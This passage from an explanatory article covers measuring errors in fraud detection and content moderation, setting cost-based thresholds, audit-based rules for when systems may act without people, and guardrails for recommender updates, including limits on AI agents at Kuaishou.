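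A team that forgot to multiply by 20 would divide 4,000 by 14,000 and conclude that the rule caught 29% of fraud. The figure of 0.89 applies when the rule blocks everything that scores above 50. During the experiment, the system stops only about 76,000 frauds, or 84%, because it lets 4,000 through. The sample also shows that about 20,000 of the 100,000 customers who scored above 50 were honest, which the company could not have learned from disputes.

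The calculation assumes that the payments are independent, but often they aren't. A thief whose card fails may try it ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to make one random choice to allow or block for each checkout session and apply it to every attempt in that session.

### Allowing fewer payments as the score rises

If the system allows a flat 5% of the payments it would otherwise block, most of the money spent goes to confirming predictions that were already nearly certain. A payment that scores 51 has an uncertain outcome worth learning, while one that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud. Manapat therefore lowers the chance of allowing a payment as its score rises, perhaps to one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at the top. Because payments now have different chances of being allowed, they need different weights. If a payment has probability π of being allowed, the team counts it as 1/π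 payments when the system allows it and as zero when the system blocks it. Each payment then counts as π × 1/π = 1 on average, so the weighted total estimates what would have happened if the system had blocked nothing. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, works only if π is never zero.

Manapat applies it to a handful of payments, of which these four went through:

| Score | Chance of being allowed | Weight | Outcome |
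|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Honest |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Honest |
| 65 | 0.2 | 5 | Fraud |

Blocking payments that score above 50 would stop payments with a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 5/9, or 0.56. All the fraud has a total weight of 6, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83. Raising the threshold to 62 would increase precision to 1 and keep recall at 0.83. The team can test any number of new thresholds and models on the same table without trying them on customers, and it can train a new model on the same weighted payments.

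To see the saving, suppose the 100,000 payments above the line fall into three bands.

| Score | Payments | Frauds | Frauds accepted at a flat 5% | Falling rate | Frauds accepted at the falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70 | 30,000 | 13,500 | 675 | 10% | 1,350 |
| 70–90 | 30,000 | 27,000 | 1,350 | 3% | 810 |
| 90–100 | 40,000 | 39,500 | 1,975 | 0.5% | 198 |
| Total | 100,000 | 80,000 | 4,000 | | 2,358 |

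The falling rate accepts 41% less fraud. The margin of error on the estimate of 80,000 rises only from 900 to about 1,000 if the team works out the share of fraud in each band and multiplies it by the number of payments in that band. Adding up the weights instead would give a margin of nearly 6,000, because each fraud in the top band counts as 200 and the number allowed there varies by chance.

At Stripe, Manapat's team calculated precision and recall over a rolling 90 days, and the estimates fluctuated. If the system allows one in 10,000 of the payments with the top score, each allowed payment has a weight of 10,000, so the estimate shifts abruptly when that payment enters the 90-day window and again when it leaves. To measure the uncertainty, Manapat suggests drawing rows from the table at random, with repeats, until there are as many as before, then recalculating the estimate. After 1,000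 rounds, the spread of the results shows how reliable the original estimate is.

There is good evidence that the weighting works on live payments, though for a different decision. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) describes software that adjusts payment requests to make banks more likely to authorise them. Adyen, a payment company, compared weighted estimates from past data with a year of live tests, and the correlation was above 0.8 every week. The random variation mostly disappeared after about a million transactions, which is more than many shops handle in a year. Adyen uses the estimates to choose which versions to test live.

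### Whether it is right to accept fraud on purpose

Manapat treats the fraud that a team lets through as a budget. In a hypothetical example, a risk team allows $10,000 a month for it, which covers 50 frauds at an average cost of $200. If 80% of the payments let through are fraudulent, as in the first example, the team would also let through about 12 honest payments. It could then use the 62 outcomes to measure precision to within about 10 percentage points.

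A payment company that lets suspected fraud through as an experiment may not bear the loss itself. Manapat explains that when a cardholder disputes a charge, the business that sold the goods usually loses the money. These businesses are the payment company's customers, and they pay for the experiment unless the company refunds them. The cardholder also has to notice and dispute the charge, and the thief keeps the goods.

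The reason to let a sample of suspicious payments through anyway is to find the people the system wrongly refuses. In Manapat's example there were 20,000 of them, and nobody would have known without the sample. A company that never checks avoids 4,000 frauds but may go on refusing honest customers for years. That seems to justify letting through some £40 card purchases if the company covers the losses and caps the amount, but it doesn't justify letting through a suspicious £9,000 transfer, which the bank would probably never recover.

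Banks often have the better option of asking the customer whether a payment was genuine. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) studies card data from a system in which investigators contacted cardholders to check payments. A bank could do the same for a random sample of blocked payments and get most of the answers without accepting any fraud. But an online shop may only have the phone number that the buyer entered, so if the buyer is a thief, the shop would be asking the thief. Asking also fails for scams in which the customer believes the payee is honest.

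Video sites have no comparable excuse for showing people a suspected assault video, since a reviewer can judge it without an audience.

### How many cases to check

The margin of error depends on how many cases the team checks, and hardly at all on how many decisions the system made. If a share *p* of *n* random checks turn out to be errors, the 95% range is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

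Manapat's 4,000 frauds out of 5,000 give an estimate of 80%, plus or minus 1.1 points. A company a hundredth of the size would find about 40 out of 50, which gives the same estimate with a margin of 11 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

When errors are rare, the precision of the estimated error rate depends more on how many errors reviewers find than on how many decisions they check. If they find *k* errors, the margin of error is about 2/√*k* of the estimated rate, so 16 errors give a margin of 50% and 100 errors give 20%. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, reviewers need to check about 100,000 decisions to find 100 errors.

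A team that finds no errors in a random sample can still put an upper limit on the error rate. If one decision in 1,000 were wrong, the chance of drawing 3,000 at random and finding no errors would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a team that checks 3,000 decisions and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. In general the limit is about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of decisions checked, so 300 checks without an error give a limit of about 1%. A single error among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

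At two minutes each, 3,000 checks take 100 hours. Even if reviewers find no errors, a company with 10 million payments a day could still be making nearly 10,000 wrong decisions daily. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss half, 3,000 clean checks support only the claim that the error rate is below 0.2%. The team also has to fix the number of checks in advance, because if it restarts the count after every error, it will eventually get a clean run by luck.

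If reviewers found no errors in a sample from March, that is weak evidence about the system in June, because of drift. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) therefore includes the age of audit evidence, along with reviewers' workload, among the factors for deciding what to automate.

#### Rare harms

Simple random samples contain too few cases of the rarest harms to be of much use. Suppose one view in 100,000 on a video site is of an assault. A random sample of 4,000 views a day would include one about every 25 days. Now suppose a model that scores clips for violence puts 1% of all views into a high-risk group, and that group contains 80% of the assault views, or one in every 1,250 views in the group. If reviewers check 2,000 views a day from this group and 2,000 from the rest, they would find about 1.6 assault views a day on average, 40 times as many as with the random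 sample. To estimate the overall rate, the team multiplies the rate found in the high-risk group by 0.01 and the rate found in the rest by 0.99, then adds the two results.

The low-risk views would still make the published figure unstable, because reviewers would find an assault there only about once in 250 days, and it would count 99 times as much as one from the high-risk group. If the team stopped checking these views, the figure would be steadier, but it would leave out the model's worst errors, which are the assaults it wrongly rates as low-risk.

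### Counting views instead of clips

Suppose the earlier video site gets 200,000 uploads and 200 million views a day, and 200 of the new clips break the rules. One of them gets 400,000 views and the other 199 get 50 each. Rule-breaking clips then make up 0.1% of uploads but about 0.2% of views. If moderators remove the 199 obscure clips, the rule-breaking share of uploads falls almost to zero, but the share of views barely changes. To measure what people see, the site should sample views at random from its records, so that each draw is 8,000 times as likely to pick the popular clip as any one of the obscure ones.

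Prevalence is the share of all views that fall on rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) argued for measuring it partly because people often see harmful content that nobody detected or reported, which a count of removals leaves out. YouTube removed 11.15 million videos between April and June 2026, according to Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US* (2026), but that count doesn't measure how much harm the videos did. In the last quarter of 2019, 64.7% of the videos YouTube removed had never been viewed, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

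Meta publishes prevalence separately for each type of violation. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, an increase Meta attributes to real-world events. Nudity and sexual activity fell to 0.07–0.08%. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Because a sample with no violations doesn't prove a rate of zero, Meta can estimate only an upper limit for the rarest violations, according to its *prevalence metric* page.

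YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, which covers nearly all its rules together and so isn't comparable with Meta's figures. Google's *Transparency Report* gives the rate as 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024, down from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017. The rate excludes spam and livestreams that never became ordinary videos, and the 2017 figure covers only the last 28 days of the quarter, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*.

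Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Google paid to assess the method, describes how YouTube calculates the rate. A model scores videos for risk, and YouTube divides views into four score bands plus a fifth group for videos without a score. Reviewers check a random sample from each group. Every day, YouTube adjusts the five sample sizes based on the violation rates of the past 90 days.

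For a hypothetical population in which 0.2% of views break the rules, Barnett calculates that 4,000 checks a day divided in this way give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 checks to do as well. Still, the 95% range for a single day would be about 0.09% to 0.31%, so a doubling of the rate could easily go unnoticed that day. Averaging the daily estimates over a quarter shrinks the margin to about 0.01 points, which matches what YouTube published at the time.

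Barnett found the method sound, but did not have access to the underlying data. (His conclusion gives the rate as 0.01%, but his table gives 0.18%. He apparently confused the rate with the margin of error.) An outside auditor also checked Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated, in an opinion included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022).

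A low percentage can still be a large number of views, and the number is hard to tell because YouTube didn't publish its total views. CNET's *YouTube shares how many times rule-breaking videos get viewed* (2021) made this objection and added that a view counts even if the person stopped watching before the violation. On the invented site with 200 million daily views, a rate of 0.085% would mean 170,000 views of rule-breaking videos a day.

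Prevalence covers only content that breaks the rules, so it would miss the rise in crash-diet clips described earlier, which were legal and allowed. The site can use the same method to count those clips instead. Among 2,000 random views by teenagers, reviewers would expect to find about 10 crash-diet clips before the update and 40 after it, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

### When reviewers get it wrong

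Reviewers' mistakes can bias an estimate however many cases they check. If the true rate is *p*, and reviewers recognise a share *s* of violations and wrongly mark a share *f* of harmless cases, then

measured rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose 0.1% of views break the rules, and reviewers catch 90% of those (*s*) but also wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless views (*f*). The measured rate is 0.09% + 0.10%, or 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. This is the same base-rate problem as in fraud detection, but the errors come from reviewers instead of a detector. If the team knows *s* and *f*, it can recover the true rate as (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

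Published ranges usually leave out reviewer error. Google acknowledges that its confidence intervals "do not take into account rater quality", and Barnett didn't assess the quality of the reviews. If YouTube's reviewers wrongly marked one in every 2,000 harmless views as violating, those mistakes would add 0.05 percentage points, more than half of the latest figure. There is no evidence that they make that many mistakes, and Barnett lists several precautions, including advice from language experts and a 14-day wait for corrections. Even so, the range of 0.08–0.09% understates the uncertainty.

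At the end of 2025, Meta's estimate of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attribute the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work. Meta also announced that it would begin using AI tools to measure prevalence. That could make labels more consistent, but if similar models remove content and label the sample, both may miss the same violations. Rule changes can also affect the figure. Google notes that a stricter gambling policy slightly raised YouTube's rate in early 2025.

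The usual check is to have two reviewers label the same views independently, but their raw agreement rate is misleading when violations are rare. With the error rates above, two reviewers would agree on 99.8% of views, even though more than half of the views each one marked as violations would be harmless. Looking only at the views that at least one of them marked is more useful. A sample of 4,000 views would contain about 12 of these, few enough for an expert to settle each one. Finding violations that both reviewers missed requires a further sample of the views they both passed, preferably weighted towards high scores. None of this catches a mistake in the guidelines, because all the reviewers would follow the same ones.

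Fraud teams have the advantage of being able to check a reviewer's decision to release a payment against what happened afterwards, because a later dispute may prove the decision wrong. They can't do this for payments she refused, which have the same selective labels problem as payments the system blocks.

### Reviewing the riskiest cases or some at random

Most fraud teams have far more suspicious cases than they can review, so every random check means one fewer check on a likely fraud. Carcillo and colleagues tested this trade-off on 12 million card transactions over 60 days. Investigators could review 100 of about 200,000 transactions a day, and the model learned from the results. Replacing five of the 100 riskiest cases with random ones made detection significantly worse.

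The researchers did improve the model without any extra human review, by taking 1,000 random unreviewed transactions a day and labeling them all genuine. Since only about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent, about two of those labels were wrong each day, but the model learned much more about ordinary payments. Precision among the 100 riskiest cases improved by 5.84%.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, reached a different result with simulated insurance claims. Each claim had two characteristics, scored from 0 to 1, and the model had to estimate how much each contributed to the risk of fraud. When the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted risk, it always chose one with both characteristics at 1. The model could then estimate their combined effect but not their separate effects, and after 1,000 investigations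 its estimates had settled on wrong values. When the insurer chose claims at random, with riskier claims more likely to be picked, the estimates settled on the true values. The researchers conjecture that a strategy will lead to correct estimates under certain conditions, but have not proved it.

The two results are compatible. Carcillo and colleagues measured how much fraud a team catches over two months, and their random cases were almost all genuine. Revelas and colleagues measured whether a model eventually learns the truth, and their random choices still favoured risky claims. Their simulation also puts the standard approach at an unusual disadvantage, because real claims vary and an insurer can't investigate the same extreme claim 1,000 times. Together, the results suggest that a team training a model should make its random choices mostly among fairly suspicious cases.

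The main reason to take an audit sample is to measure errors, but neither study tested random checks for this purpose. Five checks a day would be too few for it as well. That is 300 checks over 60 days, and if all were clean, the team could conclude only that less than 1% of transactions were fraudulent, when the actual rate was about 0.2%.

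## Deciding which actions the system may take alone

In the phone example, the shop approves payments that score below 0.10 and blocks those that score above 0.90. Those thresholds were arbitrary. A company can calculate its own from the cost of each mistake, but it also needs evidence that the system can safely apply them without a person.

### Thresholds from costs

Suppose a payment has a chance *p* of being fraudulent.

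- If the shop approves it, the shop loses *L* when it turns out to be fraud, so approving costs *pL* on average.
- If the shop blocks it, a false decline costs *C* when the buyer is honest, so blocking costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average.
- If an analyst reviews it and always reaches the right answer, the cost is *r*, the price of the review.

Approving is cheaper than reviewing when *p* is below *r*/*L*, and blocking is cheaper than reviewing when *p* is above 1 − *r*/*C*. With *L* = $100, *C* = $15 and *r* = $3, the shop should approve below 3%, block above 80%, and review everything in between.

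| Chance of fraud | Cost of approving | Cost of blocking | Cost of reviewing | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.00 | $14.85 | $3.00 | Approve |
| 13% | $13.00 | $13.05 | $3.00 | Review |
| 50% | $50.00 | $7.50 | $3.00 | Review |
| 90% | $90.00 | $1.50 | $3.00 | Block |

If there is no time for a review, the shop can only approve or block. The two have the same expected cost when *p* = *C*/(*C* + *L*), which is 15/115, or about 13%. At that cut-off the shop blocks some buyers who are about 87% likely to be honest, because a missed fraud costs nearly seven times as much as a false decline.

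The result depends heavily on *C*, the hardest cost to estimate. A shop can look up its profit on a lost sale, but Tax and colleagues note that damage to its reputation is difficult to measure. If refused customers tend not to come back and *C* is really $50, the single cut-off rises from 13% to 33%.

A review is worthwhile only if its cost, *r*, is less than *LC*/(*L* + *C*), which is about $13 here. For a $12 lunch where a false decline costs the café $2, the limit is $1.71, so a $3 review is never worthwhile and the system should decide alone.

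These thresholds also require calibrated scores. Without them, a team can try different cut-offs on past payments and keep the one that would have cost least, which Tax and colleagues call empirical thresholding. For this, the team needs outcomes for payments the system would normally block, which it can get by letting a sample of them through.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) adds the cost of reviewers' mistakes to the price of a review. If analysts get 90% of cases right, the shop should approve cases with a fraud probability below about 5% and block those above about 45%, instead of the 3% and 80% that apply when reviewers make no mistakes. Review can reduce accuracy if reviewers are right less often than the model on the cases they receive. In the paper's data, which concern river temperatures and not fraud, the model was right on about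 93% of the cases it would have passed to reviewers.

### When there are too many cases to review

The formulas assume that an analyst is free for every payment in the review band. Suppose the company with 240 reviewers on duty can check 50,000 cases a day, but 80,000 payments have a chance of fraud between 3% and 80%. Yu and colleagues show that the company should review the cases where a review is expected to save the most money. For a $100 payment, reviewing instead of taking the cheaper automatic action saves about $10 at a 13% chance of fraud, $4.50 at 50% and $2 at 5%.

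The company should therefore narrow the band from both ends by raising the review cost used in its calculation above the real cost until analysts can handle the number of cases. At $6 the band runs from 6% to 60%, so the system approves some payments and blocks others that an analyst would have checked. Analysts should review large payments first. If the costs of missing fraud and of blocking a genuine payment both grow with the amount, reviewing a $2,000 payment with a 4% chance of fraud saves $77 on average, more than reviewing any $100 payment.

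A company that keeps the wide band anyway will have cases where time runs out before an analyst decides. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, simulated this for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A Pix transfer takes seconds, and the sending bank can't reverse it. In 2025 the central bank's recovery scheme returned only about 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, the transfer then goes through unless an analyst has refused it.

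The researchers compared two rules. The first used fixed thresholds to flag high-scoring transfers for review and automatically block those with the highest scores. The second never blocked transfers automatically, and it flagged fewer as the review queue grew.

| | Fixed thresholds, six analysts | Fixed thresholds, three analysts | Queue-aware, six analysts | Queue-aware, three analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
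| Flagged cases that expired without review | 2% | 77% | 1% | 12% |
| Victims' money stopped before it left | 57% | 24% | 52% | 40% |
| Victims' money finally lost | 12% | 32% | 22% | 31% |

With a full team, the fixed rule lost less money because it blocked the most suspicious transfers without using analyst time, but that advantage disappeared when the team was halved. A rule that both blocked the highest-scoring transfers and adjusted to the queue might have done better than either, but the simulation didn't include one. Scheduling mattered as much as headcount. When six analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day instead of following the volume of transfers, 52% of the fixed rule's flagged cases expired.

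A bank can't use the simulation to decide how many analysts to hire, because the researchers had no data on analysts' speed or accuracy. They assumed that analysts spend about six minutes on each case, refuse 55% of the scam transfers they review, and wrongly refuse 3% of the honest ones. With that accuracy and the costs in the earlier example, the review band for scams would run only from about 6% to 19%.

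The same simulation, repeated with progressively worse models, shows how automatic blocking can go wrong. The worst model gave its maximum score to so many transfers that the fixed rule blocked 422,800 honest ones in 20 days, compared with about 400 for a good model. The rule still reduced victims' losses from 78% of the money at stake to 55%, but adding an assumed cost for each false decline brought the total to nearly eight times the money at stake. A bank can limit this kind of failure by capping how many payments the system may block in an hour.

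### Learning to defer

The cost formulas treat all analysts as equally good at all cases. In learning to defer, engineers train a model to choose whether the software or a particular analyst decides each case. An older method, rejection learning, sends cases to a person when the model's confidence is low. Learning to defer also estimates whether the person would do any better. An analyst may be no better than the model at judging an unusual payment, in which case a review adds cost but no accuracy.

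The basic method has two problems in fraud departments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if one analyst is better than her colleagues at everything, the method sends her every case, when she should get only the hardest. The method also requires data on when each analyst was right, but nobody learns whether the purchases an analyst declined were actually fraudulent.

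Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, addressed the workload problem. Their system has three parts:

1. a model that estimates the chance of fraud;
2. a model that learns from past reviews how likely each analyst is to be right about a given case;
3. a solver that assigns a whole batch of cases at once, minimising expected errors without exceeding anyone's workload.

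The training gives more weight to costlier errors and needs only one analyst's decision on each past case. The researchers tested the system on a million synthetic bank account applications, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these between a classifier and nine simulated analysts. It cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, and in every scenario it did about as well as the alternatives or better.

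The analysts' errors followed fixed formulas based on the features of each application, so they are probably easier to predict than a tired person's. *FiFAR* (2023), which introduced a fraud dataset with 50 simulated analysts, explains that such simulations are common in this research because large records of human decisions are scarce and expensive to collect. Alves and colleagues also gave the classifier and each analyst roughly a tenth of the cases. Their experiment therefore tested who should handle a flagged case, not how many cases the system can safely decide alone.

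A simpler rule than learning to defer may work as well. When Yu and colleagues predicted whether a river would become too warm for salmon, two versions of learning to defer cost 1.05 and 1.31 a day, where 1 is the price of a review. A rule that sent the cases with the least confident predictions for review cost 0.42. The study covered one river and used illustrative costs, but its result is a reason for a fraud team to try calibrated scores and cost thresholds first.

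Selecting which cases people review may also affect their judgement. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) gives the example of an airport screener who receives only false alarms about pointed objects and starts to let them through. This is a hypothesis, but a fraud analyst whose queue is nearly all honest customers could develop the same habit.

### Why a good score is not enough

All these methods take the model's scores as given. Near-perfect ranking of last year's payments is not evidence that the payments a model approves today are safe. Jie Deng's framework in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* uses the score only to propose which payments the system might handle alone. Whether the system may do so depends on recent random audits.

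#### What past labels cannot prove

Deng begins with a proof that past labels can't establish the current error rate. The labels for payments the system approves today haven't arrived yet, so those payments could all be honest or all be fraudulent, and the records so far, including every score and audit result, would be the same. A procedure that relies only on these records must make the same decision in both cases. If it permits automation, it does so even in the case where every approval is wrong.

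No sensible person expects every payment to turn fraudulent overnight. But the reason for not expecting it is a belief about how fast fraud can change, and the records alone can't supply that belief. Deng's solution is to make the company state it as a number before it sees the audit results. The system may then take an action alone only if

upper bound on the audited error rate + (assumed change per day × average age of the audits in days) ≤ the company's limit.

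The upper bound allows for sampling error, and the second term allows for any rise in the error rate since the audits. Suppose the limit is 2%, the upper bound is 1.5% and the audits are 15 days old on average. If the company assumes that the error rate could rise by 0.02 percentage points a day, the total is 1.8% and the system may act alone. At 0.05 points a day, the total is 2.25%, which is over the limit, so it may not.

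This limit applies to the average payment the system approves, whereas the 3% threshold in the cost example applies to the riskiest one. A company can use both by setting a threshold from the costs and then checking whether the audits support it.

#### The seven steps

In each period, such as a day, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose payments to audit at random, each with the same known chance.
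2. Use only the audit labels that have already arrived.
3. For each possible threshold, count the audits and errors in a time window fixed in advance, and work out the audits' average age.
4. Calculate the upper bound, add the allowance for age, and accept the threshold only if the total is within the limit.
5. Use the highest accepted threshold for approving and the lowest for blocking. If none passes for one of these actions, switch that automatic action off.
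6. If the two thresholds overlap, keep automatic approval and switch off automatic blocking.
7. Send all other payments to people, and count the audits of automated payments as part of the same workload.

Deng illustrates the result with a decision record for one day of IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments from a 2019 competition. The candidate action was to approve payments that scored 0.0373 or less. Reviewers had audited 6,643 such payments and found 85 frauds, or 1.28%, and the audits were 15.2 days old on average. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, well above 1.28% because the procedure tests up to 80 thresholds every day and must guard against one passing by luck. With no allowance for drift, 1.906% was within the 2% limit, so the system could approve those payments alone.

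The system approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments and blocked none. People decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, so they reviewed 798, or 24.4% of all payments. Later labels showed that 41 of the approved payments, or 1.48%, were fraudulent. The threshold passed narrowly. If the company had assumed that the error rate could rise by even 0.01 percentage points a day, the total would have been about 2.06%, and the threshold would have failed.

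#### What the experiments found

Deng replayed 112 days of IEEE-CIS payments with different audit rates, assuming each label took three days to arrive. People review the payments the system doesn't handle plus a share of those it does, so the share the system handled alone can be calculated from the total workload.

| Share of payments audited | Total share reviewed by people | Implied share handled by the system |
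|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% | 77% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 85% |
| 20% | 29.5% | 88% |
| 30% | 37.6% | 89% |

Auditing 5% of payments produced too little evidence, so more payments went to human reviewers. Raising the audit rate from 10% to 30% increased the share of payments the system could handle alone by only about four percentage points and took up much more of the reviewers' time.

The assumption about drift had a larger effect. In the main experiment, with a 10% audit rate, the system handled 84.4% of payments when Deng assumed no drift. This fell to 53.0% when the assumed daily drift was 1% of the risk limit, and to 5.4% when it was 2.5%. With a 2% limit, that last figure is a drift of 0.05 percentage points a day, which uses up more than a third of the limit over about 15 days.

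The right allowance is hard to know. Deng tried to estimate it from earlier audits, but they were too sparse. In a separate test, Deng simulated cases where the true error rate was slightly above the limit. If the company assumed no drift when there was some, the procedure permitted unsafe automation up to 99.96% of the time. With the correct allowance, it did so at most about 4% of the time. With an allowance 50% too high, it almost never did, but it also rejected nearly all the safe cases. The framework makes the assumption about drift explicit, but someone still has to justify the allowance chosen.

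Automatic blocking never passed Deng's test on either of the two payment datasets. The test allowed at most 5% of blocked payments to be legitimate, a much stricter limit than the cost formula gives. In Manapat's example, 20% of the payments above the blocking threshold were legitimate. A company may accept that rate because each false decline costs little, but it would be refusing one honest customer for every four frauds it stops.

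The limit also has to suit the data. About 3.7% of the IEEE-CIS payments were fraudulent, so the system had to be selective to keep the rate below 2% among the payments it approved. If only one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a system could meet a 2% limit by approving everything. A low fraud rate may also explain a result that went against Deng's expectations. On synthetic account applications, the system kept handling 99% of cases even with the largest allowance for drift, but only about 1.3% of those applications were fraudulent. The limit also applies to the number of fraudulent payments, not their value. On a set of European card payments, the fraudulent share of the approved money was about three times the fraudulent share of approved payments.

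The framework did not clearly outperform simpler policies. On IEEE-CIS, thresholds fixed once from earlier audits let the system handle 81.9% of payments and exceeded the risk limit in slightly fewer periods than Deng's procedure, which let it handle 84.4%. The framework's main advantage is that it records why the system may act and withdraws permission when the evidence gets old.

The evidence is also limited because Deng simulated the audits and the label delays, using old public datasets that had informed earlier versions of the research. The workload figures count reviews but not how long each takes or how long cases wait, which made a large difference in the Pix simulation. The workload is also far more than most fraud teams could handle. At two minutes a case, a company with 10 million payments a day would need about 11,500 reviewers to check 24% of them. The company could audit a much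 smaller share, since the bound depends on the number of audits, but the 16% or so of payments that the system couldn't approve would still need about 7,400 reviewers.

The last step also works only if a person can take over, which isn't possible at an online checkout. When the system loses permission to act alone there, the company can't send the payment to review, so it has to decide beforehand what to do instead. It could ask the customer for a code, accept the order but delay shipping, or use the single cut-off from the cost formula, knowing that it lacks current evidence for that cut-off.

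### Limits for a recommender

It's hard to estimate the monetary cost of one bad recommendation, and much of the harm appears only across many users' feeds. Recommendation teams therefore limit which items the system may show, how far an item may spread before someone checks it, and how many users receive a new version of the system.

#### Eligible items and caps on reach

An eligibility rule removes items before the ranking model scores them, so the model can't promote them. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes two filters that remove outdated items. Users reported such items too rarely for reports to show within one experiment whether the filters worked, so raters checked items sampled weekly for four weeks from users with and without the filters. In a separate two-month comparison, users with the filters dismissed fewer recommendations and engaged more, even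 though the ranking model had fewer items to choose from.

A cap on reach, such as the earlier limit of 10,000 viewers before a reviewer watches a clip, gives people time to act, but a site also needs a rule for lifting it. Pinterest uses a related idea to measure how well it tries out new content. According to *PinEqualizer* (2026), an item "graduates" once its engagement becomes predictable. But predictable engagement isn't evidence that an item is harmless, so lifting a safety cap should depend on a reviewer's check or a low rate of complaints.

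Sites can also cap the share of a feed that any one category takes up. In the earlier example, a limit of one crash-diet clip in every 100 in a teenager's feed would have prevented the update from raising the share to one in 50.

#### Staged release and guardrail measures

In a staged release, a new version goes to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, then to 10% and so on, while a randomly chosen control group keeps the old version. *GoalRank* (2025) describes a test on a short-video app with over half a billion daily users. The team split users at random into eight groups and spent at least 14 days comparing the existing system, the new one, and a mixture in which the new one served 30% of the traffic.

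The team judges the new version by a target, such as viewing time, and by guardrail measures, which the new version must not make much worse. For example, *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports that when the job site Wantedly Visit tested recommendations meant to keep job seekers from leaving, its team also checked whether more companies left.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) gives a strict rule for combining the two. The team releases a change only if it improves at least one target and every guardrail is "significantly non-inferior", meaning the data rule out harm larger than a margin set in advance. Suppose a video site will tolerate a rise of up to 1% in complaints. A change with an estimated rise of 0.2% passes this guardrail if the range is −0.4% to 0.8%, but fails if the range is −1.0% to 1.4%, because a rise above 1% is still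 possible. As in Deng's framework, insufficient evidence counts against automation.

Requiring a change to pass every guardrail can block many harmless changes. If each of ten independent guardrails passes a harmless change 95% of the time, all ten will pass it only about 60% of the time. Larger or longer tests reduce this problem.

A guardrail for crash-diet clips would have caught the earlier update at the first stage, when only 1% of teenagers had received it. But this works only if someone has thought to count those clips and the company keeps the results. *AutoLR* (2026) reviewed past tests of two feeds and found that guardrails had blocked some candidates that passed on the main score. Usable guardrail records survived for only part of one feed's tests and for none of the other's.

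#### AI agents that change the recommender

At the Chinese video app Kuaishou, AI agents now propose changes to the recommender, write the code and run the experiments. *AgentX* (2026), by the team that built them, describes several limits on what they may do:

- The agents can change only the parameters on an approved list.
- Each change goes to a small share of traffic first, and the system halts it if monitoring detects instability.
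- A change qualifies for release only if its main benefit is statistically significant and above a minimum size, and no guardrail shows unacceptable damage.
- Severe damage blocks a change automatically, while moderate damage sends it to a person.

In three weeks, three of these automated workers turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for release. The team reports that these changes raised time spent in the app by 0.56%.

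The guardrails are looser than the strict rule above. The agents combine several business measures into one score, so a gain on one can make up for a loss on another, and a very profitable change can go ahead despite moderate damage if an exception review allows it. The developers argue that letting every measure veto a change would reject good changes because of random noise. That concern is fair, but this design lets extra viewing time outweigh harm to users unless a person objects. The team also reports that each worker's output doubled weekly. If that continued, the number of cases needing a person would grow just as fast, and the reviewers would face the same capacity problem as fraud analysts.

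Testing many ideas also produces false successes. If all 374 ideas had reached a live test and none had worked, about nine would still have shown a significant improvement at the usual 5% level. The actual number was probably lower, because the agents discard weak ideas earlier and require a minimum effect. Still, separate tests can't measure the combined effect of the released changes.

#### Long-term holdout groups

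A holdout group keeps an old version of the system while everyone else receives each update, so comparing the two groups measures the updates' combined effect. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Netflix, report one such experiment there in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. It covered 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days from February to April 2025, and the holdout group kept the recommender as it was at the start.

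Netflix had already tested each update separately. Together they raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles people watched by 1.2%. They also moved viewing away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, although none was meant to do that. This side effect seems harmless, but a holdout could reveal a harmful one in the same way.

Holdouts can also correct misleading short-term results. Showing people new, untested items lowers engagement at first. *PinEqualizer* reports that Pinterest kept a long-term holdout group that received no new items, and found that showing new items made people more likely to keep using the site. A two-week test might have led the company to stop showing them.

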